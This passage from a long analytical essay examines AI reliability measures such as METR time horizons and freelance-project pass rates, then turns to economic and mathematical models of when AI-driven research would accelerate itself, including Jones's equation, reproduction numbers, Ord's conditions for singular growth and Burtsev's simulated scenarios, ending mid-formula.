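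Measured 80% horizons have been lower than the model implies. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, cites a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR has put the same model's 80% horizon at about 42 minutes, or 0.14 of that, though the two figures may come from different versions of its tasks. If the best models of November 2026 had the same ratio, their 80% horizon would be about 4 hours instead of 8.7. METR's curve, with the steepness this ratio implies, would put their 99% horizon at roughly 3 minutes. That figure extrapolates the curve a long way, and it mainly shows how much the answer depends on the choice of statistical model.

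Some of the discrepancy probably comes from the measurements. METR times only a few people on each task, and its March note (METR, 2026) explains how errors in those times bias the results. Correcting for the errors might raise 80% horizons by about 20% and lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though both numbers are very uncertain. The ratio for Opus 4.5 would then be about 0.25. Using a different statistical model, Alexander Barry estimated 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models.

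The rest may come from differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. Ord's formula assumes the same failure rate for all of them. Suppose that 15% of tasks at every length are impossible for an agent, and that the formula holds for the others. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Its 50% horizon falls by only 23%, but its 80% horizon falls by 73%. It has no 99% horizon, because it fails at least 15% of tasks at any length.

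Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's figures, noticed that the 50% horizon seemed to jump with Opus 4.6 in early 2026, while the 80% horizon stayed on a straight line. They suspected noise in the newest 50% estimates, and some METR staff apparently agreed.

A 99% success rate is too strict a standard for long tasks that people often get wrong. In the data Ord used, human success fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant failure rate would imply. He suggested that people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent that crossed the error-correction threshold would show the same pattern, with success levelling out on long tasks instead of repeatedly halving.

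### Feats and rates

OpenAI's largest release of mathematics can look strong or weak, depending on whether one considers the number of problems on which the model succeeded or their share of the total. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

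For research problems, 9% is a very high rate, and the model's reliability is better judged by how often it was right when it presented a result than by the other 91%. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. That is 0.4% of the total, although more errors could come to light. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, as the Xena Project noted in November, so readers don't have to rely on the model for those.

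An agent's success rate on a single attempt matters less when an automatic checker can pick out a successful attempt from several. If an agent succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, at least one of seven attempts will succeed 99% of the time. But attempts are often not independent. If an agent follows GPT-5's pattern and succeeds half the time on the tasks where its results are mixed, its overall success rate is 50% on one attempt but only 66% after seven, because it still can't do a third of the tasks.

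Retrying helps much less without a checker, because someone has to recognise the right answer. TinyFish describes a study which found that larger models still fail at easy problems and often give answers that are "apparently sensible yet wrong", so human supervisors miss the mistakes. The same article reports that Princeton researchers tested a dozen leading models released over 18 months and found that reliability had "barely budged" while capability rose quickly. *AI's Reliability Gap* says that most analysts look at AI's peak performance and neglect its average performance. That neglect does least harm in mathematics with computer-checked proofs.

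### Paid work

Jobs outside mathematics rarely come with a checker. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested agents on 240 real freelance projects, including design, video, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Many submissions were incomplete, unusable or not good enough to pay for.

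With GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, Ord's formula predicts a 3% success rate on a project of median length, close to the actual pass rate of 2%. The match may be a coincidence, because the projects varied greatly in length and most were not software. But a 2% pass rate did not contradict a two-hour horizon, although people sometimes assumed it did.

The most recent figures on paid work come from inside the AI companies and cover research and programming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents did on tasks that employees gave them. Udinmwen reports that they completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved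 at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

A success rate of 46% on three-hour tasks corresponds to a half-life of about 2.7 hours, a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success. It compares the companies' internal results with horizons that Ramez Naam derived from benchmark scores, and its ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of this gap arises because Naam uses an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the benchmarks. Applying the measured ratio of 0.14 to METR's 27 hours gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, still about 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

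Two other differences probably exaggerate the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's employees know their own code, so a task that takes an employee three hours might take METR's contractors a day or more. Employees may also give agents unclear or impossible tasks, and even a small share of those would severely shorten an 80% horizon. I wouldn't treat either measure as the true one, but real assignments are clearly harder for agents than neatly defined tasks.

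Judgement is even harder to test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Yet METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if a model can clear the bar without producing a useful evaluation. Models are improving at work that AI research depends on, but from a much lower starting point than in programming.

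### Signs of the passage

If reliable generality arrives gradually, several gaps should narrow over time. One is the gap between a model's best and typical performance, which METR's six runs per task are enough to measure. A model with GPT-5's pattern, again assuming even odds on the mixed tasks, would succeed at least once in six runs on 66% of tasks and every time on 34%. A more reliable model with the same best performance would succeed every time on nearly all of that 66%. Its average score would rise too, but a rise in the average alone could also come from occasional success on new tasks.

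The ratio of the 99% horizon to the 50% horizon is a more demanding test. Under Ord's model, this ratio stays at 0.0145 however capable agents become, so both horizons can grow tenfold a year without changing it. A rising ratio would mean that agents were failing in a different way, for instance because they had begun to catch their own mistakes or because fewer tasks were completely beyond them. Researchers could look for this change first at the 80% or 90% horizon, which takes far fewer trials to measure.

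Tests in unfamiliar domains are the hardest to arrange because developers train on any benchmark that becomes popular. An evaluator could choose a line of work after a model is finished and compare the model's horizon there with its horizon in software. Freelance projects allow a rougher comparison. If the 27-hour horizon carried over to them, an agent would complete a project of median length about 74% of the time. A pass rate near that level, on kinds of work the developer had not trained for, would be good evidence of reliable generality. A low pass rate alongside excellent software scores would mean that AI had become reliable in software but not in general, which might still be enough to speed up AI research.

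## The condition under which AI research sustains its own acceleration

AI that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop, but many feedback loops in technology have not led to runaway growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips run the software that engineers use to design the next chips. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself", because better models may not help with the bottlenecks in research, and more research may not produce better models. Whether a loop keeps accelerating depends on how its strength compares with whatever slows research down, and economists have a standard equation for that comparison.

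### Two reasons why research slows down

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which we can take to be algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponents λ and β describe two effects that slow research.

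The exponent λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures crowding. Researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (2^0.7).

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate:

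g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 0.6 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by about a third each time efficiency doubles.

A fixed human staff therefore makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. To keep growth steady with these exponents, a company needs 81% more researchers for every doubling of efficiency. Most industries have faced the same problem. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that fields from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

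### Letting AI do the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If efficiency doubles, and the gain applies to running models as well as training them, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort R then grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R, and collecting the constants into k, gives

g = k · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency still requires 81% more researchers, but it now provides 100% more, so the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates with no new people or chips. This happens whenever λ is greater than β. If λ is smaller, growth continues but slows, and if the two are equal, A grows at a constant percentage rate.

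The same condition is equivalent to λ/β > 1. This ratio is a simple reproduction number for AI research: the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.6, the ratio is about 1.17, so each doubling of effort raises efficiency by more than enough to double effort again.

Suppose efficiency first doubles in six months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

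| λ − β | First doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.1 | 6 months | 6.9 months | 11.2 months | 84 months |

The equation has an exact boundary between singular and non-singular growth. In the first row, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings would take only about 90 months. This growth is singular if the exponents never change. In the last row, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, and efficiency never becomes infinite.

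The threshold would be hard to see in the first years. The first three doublings make AI eight times as efficient, and they take 17 months in the first row, 18 in the second and 19 in the third. One lucky discovery could hide differences of that size. Progress can also be fast below the threshold, since efficiency in the last row still rises a thousandfold in seven years.

### Multiplying along a loop and adding the loops

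Real AI research has more parts than Jones's equation. Better algorithms make models more capable, capable models help researchers, and researchers also need chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues draw these connections as a diagram of arrows and give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Their rule for finding the threshold has three steps:

1. Multiply the elasticities along each route that leads from the level of efficiency back to the pace at which it improves.
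2. Add up the results for all the routes.
3. Compare the total with 1.

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. If efficiency and the pace of improvement both rise by 1%, the growth rate stays the same. Growth accelerates only if the pace rises by more than 1%.

In the simplest version, efficiency affects later research in two ways. The direct effect comes mostly from using up easy ideas, and with β at 0.6 its elasticity is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The indirect effect comes through AI itself. Suppose 1% more efficiency makes AI 1% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.7%. The total is then 0.4 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the threshold. If the same gain in capability sped up research by only 0.35%, the total would be 0.75 and progress would slow down.

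Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition into three factors that researchers could try to measure separately. To do this, they assume that human work, AI work and computing power combine into a single quantity of research effort. Acceleration is then self-sustaining if

(return to research) × (response of effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The return to research is again the ratio λ/β. If efficiency has grown steadily, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Records from years when people did nearly all the work can therefore help predict what AI researchers would achieve.

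The second factor, and the hardest to estimate, is the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable. Surveys usually cover how much faster people work with AI than without it, not how much extra research a better model would bring. A company could get a lot of help from AI and still gain little from the next upgrade.

The third factor is easier to estimate because many studies have measured how capability rises with training compute. If a better algorithm has the same effect as more compute, their results apply to algorithms too. However, some algorithmic improvements have worked much better in large training runs than in small ones. If that is typical, better algorithms may stop helping once a company can no longer increase its compute. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the product of all the factors has been below 1 so far but is rising.

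This condition partly avoids the problem Chalmers warned about, that an explosion on one scale may not appear on another. If a capability index is stretched so that every gain in efficiency produces twice as large a percentage rise in the index, each 1% rise produces half as much extra research, and the product of the two stays the same. Efficiency has a natural unit, the compute needed to reach a given result, so we can determine whether it accelerates without choosing an index, though whether capability accelerates still depends on the index.

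### Full automation is a different event

In the equations, full automation of AI research is not the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and it is not enough to cross that threshold. Companies nonetheless tend to treat the point when AI can do research without people as decisive, as in Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement.

Replacing every researcher with an AI is not enough, because AI researchers face the same drags as human ones. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, progress will still slow down, since each doubling of effort brings only 0.83 doublings of efficiency. A company that replaced a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers might make a large burst of progress, but the burst would fade as the remaining ideas got harder.

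Full automation is also unnecessary, although this is less obvious because the tasks left to people might hold everything back. Tadepalli examines that worry by dividing research into tasks, whereas Jones's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Jones's equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some of the tasks, and no amount of AI work on those fully makes up for a shortage of work on the others.

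In the extreme case, research needs every task in a fixed proportion. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 10%, and research effort can rise to at most ten times what people could manage alone. At 99% the limit is a hundred times, and at 99.9% it is a thousand. People are always needed, but the limit rises as long as their share of the tasks keeps shrinking. Research can then sustain its own acceleration only if that share shrinks fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

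A higher limit is useless without enough AI labour to reach it. Tadepalli therefore arrives at two conditions, and both must hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

If the level of technology rises by 1%, each chip does η% more research on the tasks that AI can do, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The number σ measures how easily extra work on one task can replace missing work on another, and is 0 in the extreme case above.

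Suppose λ is 0.7, β is 0.6, η is 1 and μ is 0.5. The first condition holds, since 0.7 is more than 0.6. The second fails if σ is 0, because 0.35 is less than 0.6, but holds if σ is 0.5, because the right-hand side falls to 0.3. Whether the same AI progress is enough could therefore depend on how flexible research is.

The two conditions rule out different failures. If AI gets faster at what it already does but learns few new tasks, people become the bottleneck. If AI learns new tasks but gets no more efficient, a fixed stock of chips must cover more kinds of work, and the number of AI researchers never grows. Whether the acceleration sustains itself therefore depends on the slower of the two kinds of progress. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent acceleration even if both conditions hold.

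### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev reaches nearly the same threshold from the mathematics of stability, by asking whether a small extra improvement grows or dies away as it passes from one AI system to the next. His answer depends on three quantities:

reproduction number = (recursive gain × share that survives) / hardening of the frontier

The recursive gain is how much an improvement could raise the productivity of later research. The share that survives is the fraction of this gain that remains after the improvement is tested, integrated and trained into the next system. Hardening is how much harder the improvement makes further progress.

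Suppose an improvement could make later research 12% more productive, but only half of that gain, 6%, reaches the next system. If the improvement also makes further progress 5% harder, the reproduction number is 6/5, or 1.2, and the effect grows with each round. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, λ corresponds to the surviving gain and β to the added difficulty, so the reproduction number is again λ/β.

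This formula doesn't include the models' level of capability, so a company can't find the threshold by measuring how capable its models are. Two companies could use identical models and be on opposite sides of it. If a second company has a slow review process and carries over only 40% of the potential gain, its surviving gain is 4.8% and its reproduction number is 0.96. Hiring better reviewers could take it over the threshold without any change to the model. A more capable model could also be further from the threshold than its predecessor if the easy ideas had run out in the meantime.

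The speed of progress is no better a guide. A company with ten times the staff and chips may make ten times as many improvements a month, but it also uses up ideas ten times as fast, so the two effects cancel out in the ratio. Its benchmark scores could rise quickly with a ratio of 0.96 while a smaller company's rose slowly with a ratio of 1.2. In practice, extra computing power might also raise the ratio, for example by letting a company test more of the changes its AI proposes.

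Nothing dramatic happens at the moment of crossing either, since Burtsev shows that the rate at which improvements amplify passes smoothly through zero.

Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose there are three similar companies, and an improvement at one leads on average to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.2 at each of the other two. Each company is well below the threshold by itself. Together they produce 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 new improvements for each old one, so the group is above it. After ten rounds, the effect of an improvement confined to one company would have shrunk to 3% of its original size, while in the connected group it would have grown to 2.6 times that size.

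For laboratories of different sizes, Burtsev puts all the transfers into a matrix and takes its largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the total eventually grows in each round. A company that studied only its own research could correctly report a reproduction number of 0.7 while taking part in a self-sustaining acceleration. How likely this is depends on how much passes between rivals, which nobody has measured. They hire each other's staff, read the same papers and use much of the same software, but they also keep their best methods secret, as Anthropic did with those behind Claude Mythos Preview.

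### When growth pays for more computing power

The match test holds the number of chips fixed, so it leaves out the loop in which better AI earns money that buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) includes this loop in a model of the whole economy. The model links sectors in a network, where progress in one, such as chip design, can make research in another more productive. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

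*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article by the same economists for general readers, puts the condition in terms of money. Growth is explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. To check this, the economists need data on the share of income that goes to workers, the strength of diminishing returns in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over.

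On their estimates, AI would need to automate only 13% of tasks to bring on explosive growth, if it took over the same share in every sector. Automating 8% would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, so the last five percentage points add far more to growth than the first five. Automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished less in hardware research than in other research.

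The 13% should not be read as a forecast, because it rests on a formula in which extra AI work on some tasks keeps raising output by the same percentage, however far the human tasks fall behind. This formula rules out the bottlenecks that worry Tadepalli and that Davidson and colleagues think are important. With bottlenecks, a growing population of AI workers would add less and less to output, unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough to compensate. So the condition again depends on how fast automation spreads and can't be reduced to a single percentage.

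Cunningham and colleagues show how the economic loops add to the research loop. One group runs through the chips and data that companies use to train models, and another through the chips that they use for experiments and for running AI researchers. If the research loop has a strength of 0.7 and each of these groups contributes 0.2, the total is 1.1, which is above the self-sustaining threshold of 1 even though each part is well below it. This can happen inside one company, since a developer whose revenue grows can buy more chips long before AI visibly affects national output.

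With a research loop of only 0.7, AI progress in this example would fail the match test. It would pass if the system included chips that AI has paid for. This economic threshold is easier to reach, but crossing it would probably lead to a slower acceleration because factories and power stations take years to build.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* reflects this difference in its estimates of the probability that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that doubts about a purely software-driven explosion are not enough to conclude that AI progress will level off.

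Even crossing the economic threshold need not cause rapid acceleration. Davidson and colleagues say that when the feedback loops are only slightly stronger than diminishing returns, runaway growth could take many decades to arrive. At the other extreme, growth becomes infinite within six years in an illustrative simulation that assumes AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, with no bottlenecks.

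### Acceleration without general ability

Chalmers's point that self-sustaining acceleration does not require generality also follows from the condition for the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues make this explicit by distinguishing "narrow" capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from "broad" capability, which is useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research.

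An acceleration in narrow capability would probably extend to other fields where a computer can easily check the answers, such as mathematics. It could therefore widen the existing gaps in time horizons between fields, especially where good training data is scarce.

Broad abilities would accelerate too only if gains in efficiency kept carrying over to them. Suppose the elasticities for research add up to 1.1, so that efficiency is accelerating, but each 1% gain in efficiency weakens its own effect on broad abilities by 0.2%. The total for broad abilities is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so their growth slows while research speeds up. If the effect weakened by only 0.05%, the total would be 1.05 and both would accelerate.

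Spillovers could close the gap if AI researchers, while trying to raise benchmark scores, discovered how to make models learn from very few examples. Those models could then learn ordinary jobs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible but think acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term.

AI might be too narrow to sustain the acceleration of AI research. Suppose that half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can optimise, and half from one that it can't. Even if AI made the first process a thousand times cheaper, the total cost would fall by slightly less than half. Research on the first process would look explosive for a while, but then the second would account for nearly all of the remaining cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. For example,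 a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

AI research can cross the threshold and later fall back below it, because the elasticities change as research progresses. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network, where a fair test may need a large training run.

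### Whether self-improvement needs a special ability

All these conditions compare rates, so many small changes could add up to crossing the threshold. Another school of thought holds that self-improvement will always stall in systems that lack a particular ability. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that this ability is introspection. They use the word to mean that a system can simulate its own workings, evaluate the result and decide what to change, not that it is conscious.

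The idea of a threshold comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Ordinary machine tools make things simpler than themselves, whereas living things can have descendants more complex than they are. Von Neumann thought there was a critical size "below which the process of synthesis is degenerative" and above which it could become explosive.

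Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a part that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a part that copies blueprints and a part that controls the other two. It also carries a blueprint of all three. The machine follows this blueprint to build its offspring, and also copies it and gives the offspring the copy. A useful change to the blueprint therefore passes to every later generation.

Programs can refer to themselves in a similar way. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that some programs can simulate their own source code for a limited number of steps. Zhang and colleagues add a part that scores the simulation and a part that edits the code, which gives a theoretical design for a self-improving program. They prove that, in their formal model, any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite every part of itself must contain a description of its whole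 structure and a way to read it.

The "introspection threshold" is a conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without human help only if it starts with this structure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the structure does not guarantee better performance, which also depends on how well the program scores and edits itself. They prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

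On one view, today's language models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable knowledge of themselves. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, but a study of 21 models found no sign of such privileged access. A model's parameters are also far too large to fit in the text it can read at once, and there is no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control them. A system called Gödel Agent rewrites the code that directs a language model but does not change the model itself.

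The main evidence for a barrier is that when models try to improve by criticising and revising their own answers, the gains usually stop after a few rounds. One reason is that a model without outside feedback often can't tell which of its answers are wrong. AI research does get outside feedback, since researchers can train a model with a new method and measure the result. The plateau in self-criticism is therefore weak evidence that a research programme that runs experiments would stall too.

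The model is also probably the wrong place to look for the blueprint. People have improved language models for years without being able to read their own brains or most of what goes on inside the models. They needed the training code, the data and a record of the settings, all of which are in a company's files. AI agents can read and edit those files too. If the self-improving system is the whole company, as it is for Burtsev, the system may already contain an adequate description of how to build its next model.

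The conjecture is also about improvement without human help, but the reproduction number can exceed 1 while people still do part of the work. Even if Zhang and colleagues are right, a lack of introspection might therefore only mean that people are still needed, without stopping the acceleration. It would be strong evidence against the conjecture if AI agents with no access to their own internal numbers kept producing better successors, generation after generation, without human help.

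## How fast the acceleration could go, and what would slow or stop it

In Jones's equation with AI researchers, crossing the threshold by any margin leads to infinite efficiency at a finite date. If that were realistic, the threshold would be as sharp as anyone has suggested. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that the result depends on assuming that the equation has a particular form and that improvements start helping as soon as someone makes them.

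### Why the usual equation leads to infinity

Economists' models of AI research usually reduce to a power law:

dA/dt = k · A^r

When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, r is 1 + λ − β. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If r is even slightly above 1, each doubling of A takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. Every power law that gives super-exponential growth therefore also gives singular growth, in which A becomes infinite in a finite time.

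Other equations give one without the other. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A · log A

This could describe a population of AI researchers who learn a little from each other, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. The growth rate keeps rising, but doublings shorten more slowly than under a power law, and the nth doubling eventually takes time proportional to 1/n. The table compares the two patterns, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

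| Doublings completed | Each takes half as long as the last (r = 2) | The nth takes 1/n of a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 months | 35 months |
| 100 | 24 months | 62 months |
| 1,000 | 24 months | 90 months |
| 1,000,000 | 24 months | 173 months |

The doubling time shrinks towards zero in both columns. In the middle column the total time never passes 24 months, so A becomes infinite at month 24. In the last column the total time grows without limit, so A is finite at every date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this second kind of equation in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

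If research were continuous, this middle ground would be narrow. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 would make growth reach infinity in finite time again, and a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas could reduce growth to an ordinary exponential. The middle ground becomes much wider once the model includes the time that improvements take.

### Steps that take time

An AI company has to train, test and deploy a new model before that model can help build the next one. This feedback therefore comes in steps, and the length of a step, called the generation time, can be months. The volume of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also rises in steps. If they are 30 metres apart, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, so people rarely notice the steps.

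Suppose capability starts at 1, and each generation adds the square of the current level. The levels are then 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If a generation takes six months, capability is more than three million times its starting level after two and a half years. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after six months, when the stepwise version has only doubled. The stepwise version stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations have passed by then and each adds a finite amount.

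Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the successive generation times. Growth is singular if, and only if, both of these hold:

1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
2. The gains from all the generations add up to an infinite total.

If the generation times have a finite total and the capability gains do not, infinitely many generations happen by a fixed date and carry capability past every finite level. Both conditions are necessary, because only finitely many generations can happen before any date if the times have no finite total, and capability has a ceiling if the gains have a finite total.

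Larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and each generation multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Capability then grows faster than any commonly used formula, but growth isn't singular, meaning that capability doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, growth is singular even when the nth gain is only 1/n. Steepness is the rise in capability divided by the time taken, and it can become infinite at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero.

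Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a case in 1985 that meets both conditions. If AI systems took over the research that was doubling computer speeds about every two years, each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers. Successive doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, as in Chalmers's example, and infinitely many would fit into four years.

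If no doubling can take less than a month, Solomonoff's researchers complete five doublings in 46.5 months and then one a month. At the end of the fourth year, when the original model gives infinite speed, speeds have risen 64-fold, and a year later 262,144-fold. The limit removes the singularity, but speed would still multiply by 4,096 every year, which would be unlike anything in the history of technology.

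Generation time seems very likely to have a minimum. Ord notes that the loops in AI research take anywhere from seconds (rewriting the software around a model) to months (redesigning a large training run) to decades (replacing today's method of printing chips). The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains should soon run out unless the slower loops advance as well. The default expectation is therefore very fast growth without a vertical asymptote, unless there is a special reason to expect generation times near zero.

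Doubling times can hide this difference. In the example with squares, the generation time is always six months, but the average doubling time is 1.1 months during the fourth generation and 0.6 months during the fifth. The doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but there is never a singularity.

### What an explosion would look like

If each generation improves AI by a constant percentage, and generations can't get shorter than some minimum length, progress has four phases. It starts as exponential growth at a rate set by the speed of human researchers. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once generations reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Later, AI runs short of possible improvements and progress levels off. The growth rate rises only while generations are getting shorter, so it could stop rising long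 before AI comes near any limit on intelligence.

How capable AI becomes before progress levels off is a separate question from how fast it improves. Even the best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may also lack information that AI needs, particularly knowledge that people don't put into words. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would continue until it produced a perfect reasoner, since two explosions could stop at quite different levels.

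On some scales, a score could reach infinity. Suppose researchers measure how many steps an AI system completes on average between mistakes. A system that gets 99% of steps right averages 100, one that gets 99.9% right averages 1,000, and one that never fails has an infinite score. METR's time horizon behaves similarly. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be unable to learn new skills as a person does. A vertical asymptote in a chart of time horizons would therefore not show that intelligence had become unlimited.

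### Burtsev's scenarios

Burtsev simulates an acceleration from start to finish. His capability scale runs from 0 for today's AI to 1 for the most that the current style of research could achieve, with general AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. In the simulation, an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research. The scenarios differ only in how strongly better AI raises research productivity.

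| Strength of feedback | Years to general AI | Years from there to superintelligence | Level at which feedback falls below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 | Never above it |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 | Never above it |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 | About 0.3 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 | About 0.67 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 | About 0.87 |

(The last column follows from the formula and settings of his model.)

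These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys in which experts put general AI around 2050, and nobody has measured the strengths in the first column. The 72 years come from his assumption that research productivity is proportional to the square of the distance left to the limit, so at 0.8 it is only 4% of its starting value. If productivity fell less steeply, the interval without feedback would be much shorter, leaving less for feedback to compress.

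This growing difficulty is also what ends each period above the threshold. The reproduction number in the model is

(strength × share of gains that survives × distance left to the limit) / 2

The share that survives starts at one half and rises towards 1 as AI gets better, while the distance left shrinks. With a strength of 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 when capability reaches 0.2, and is back at 0.75 when general AI arrives. It falls after the peak because there is less left to find, even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

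In that scenario, the progress from general AI to superintelligence happens entirely below the threshold, yet it takes 12 years instead of 72. Research stays much more productive than it would have been without AI, even though new improvements no longer amplify themselves. Fast progress therefore doesn't start or end at the threshold. With a strength of 15, AI reaches both general ability and superintelligence while still above the threshold, and the time between them shrinks to less than six months.

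A breakthrough could start another episode. If a new kind of neural network raised the limit from 1 to 1.5 when capability was 0.4, the reproduction number in the weak scenario would jump from 0.88 to 1.62. AI research might then advance in several bursts, each ending when a set of ideas ran out.

Adding staff or money can't speed up amplification indefinitely, because every improvement still has to complete a development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 44% a year. To go faster, a company has to raise the reproduction number or shorten the cycle.

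### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers can write code and propose ideas quickly, but somebody has to run the experiments, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many. Whether this stops an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort with a standard formula from economics:

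F = (γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

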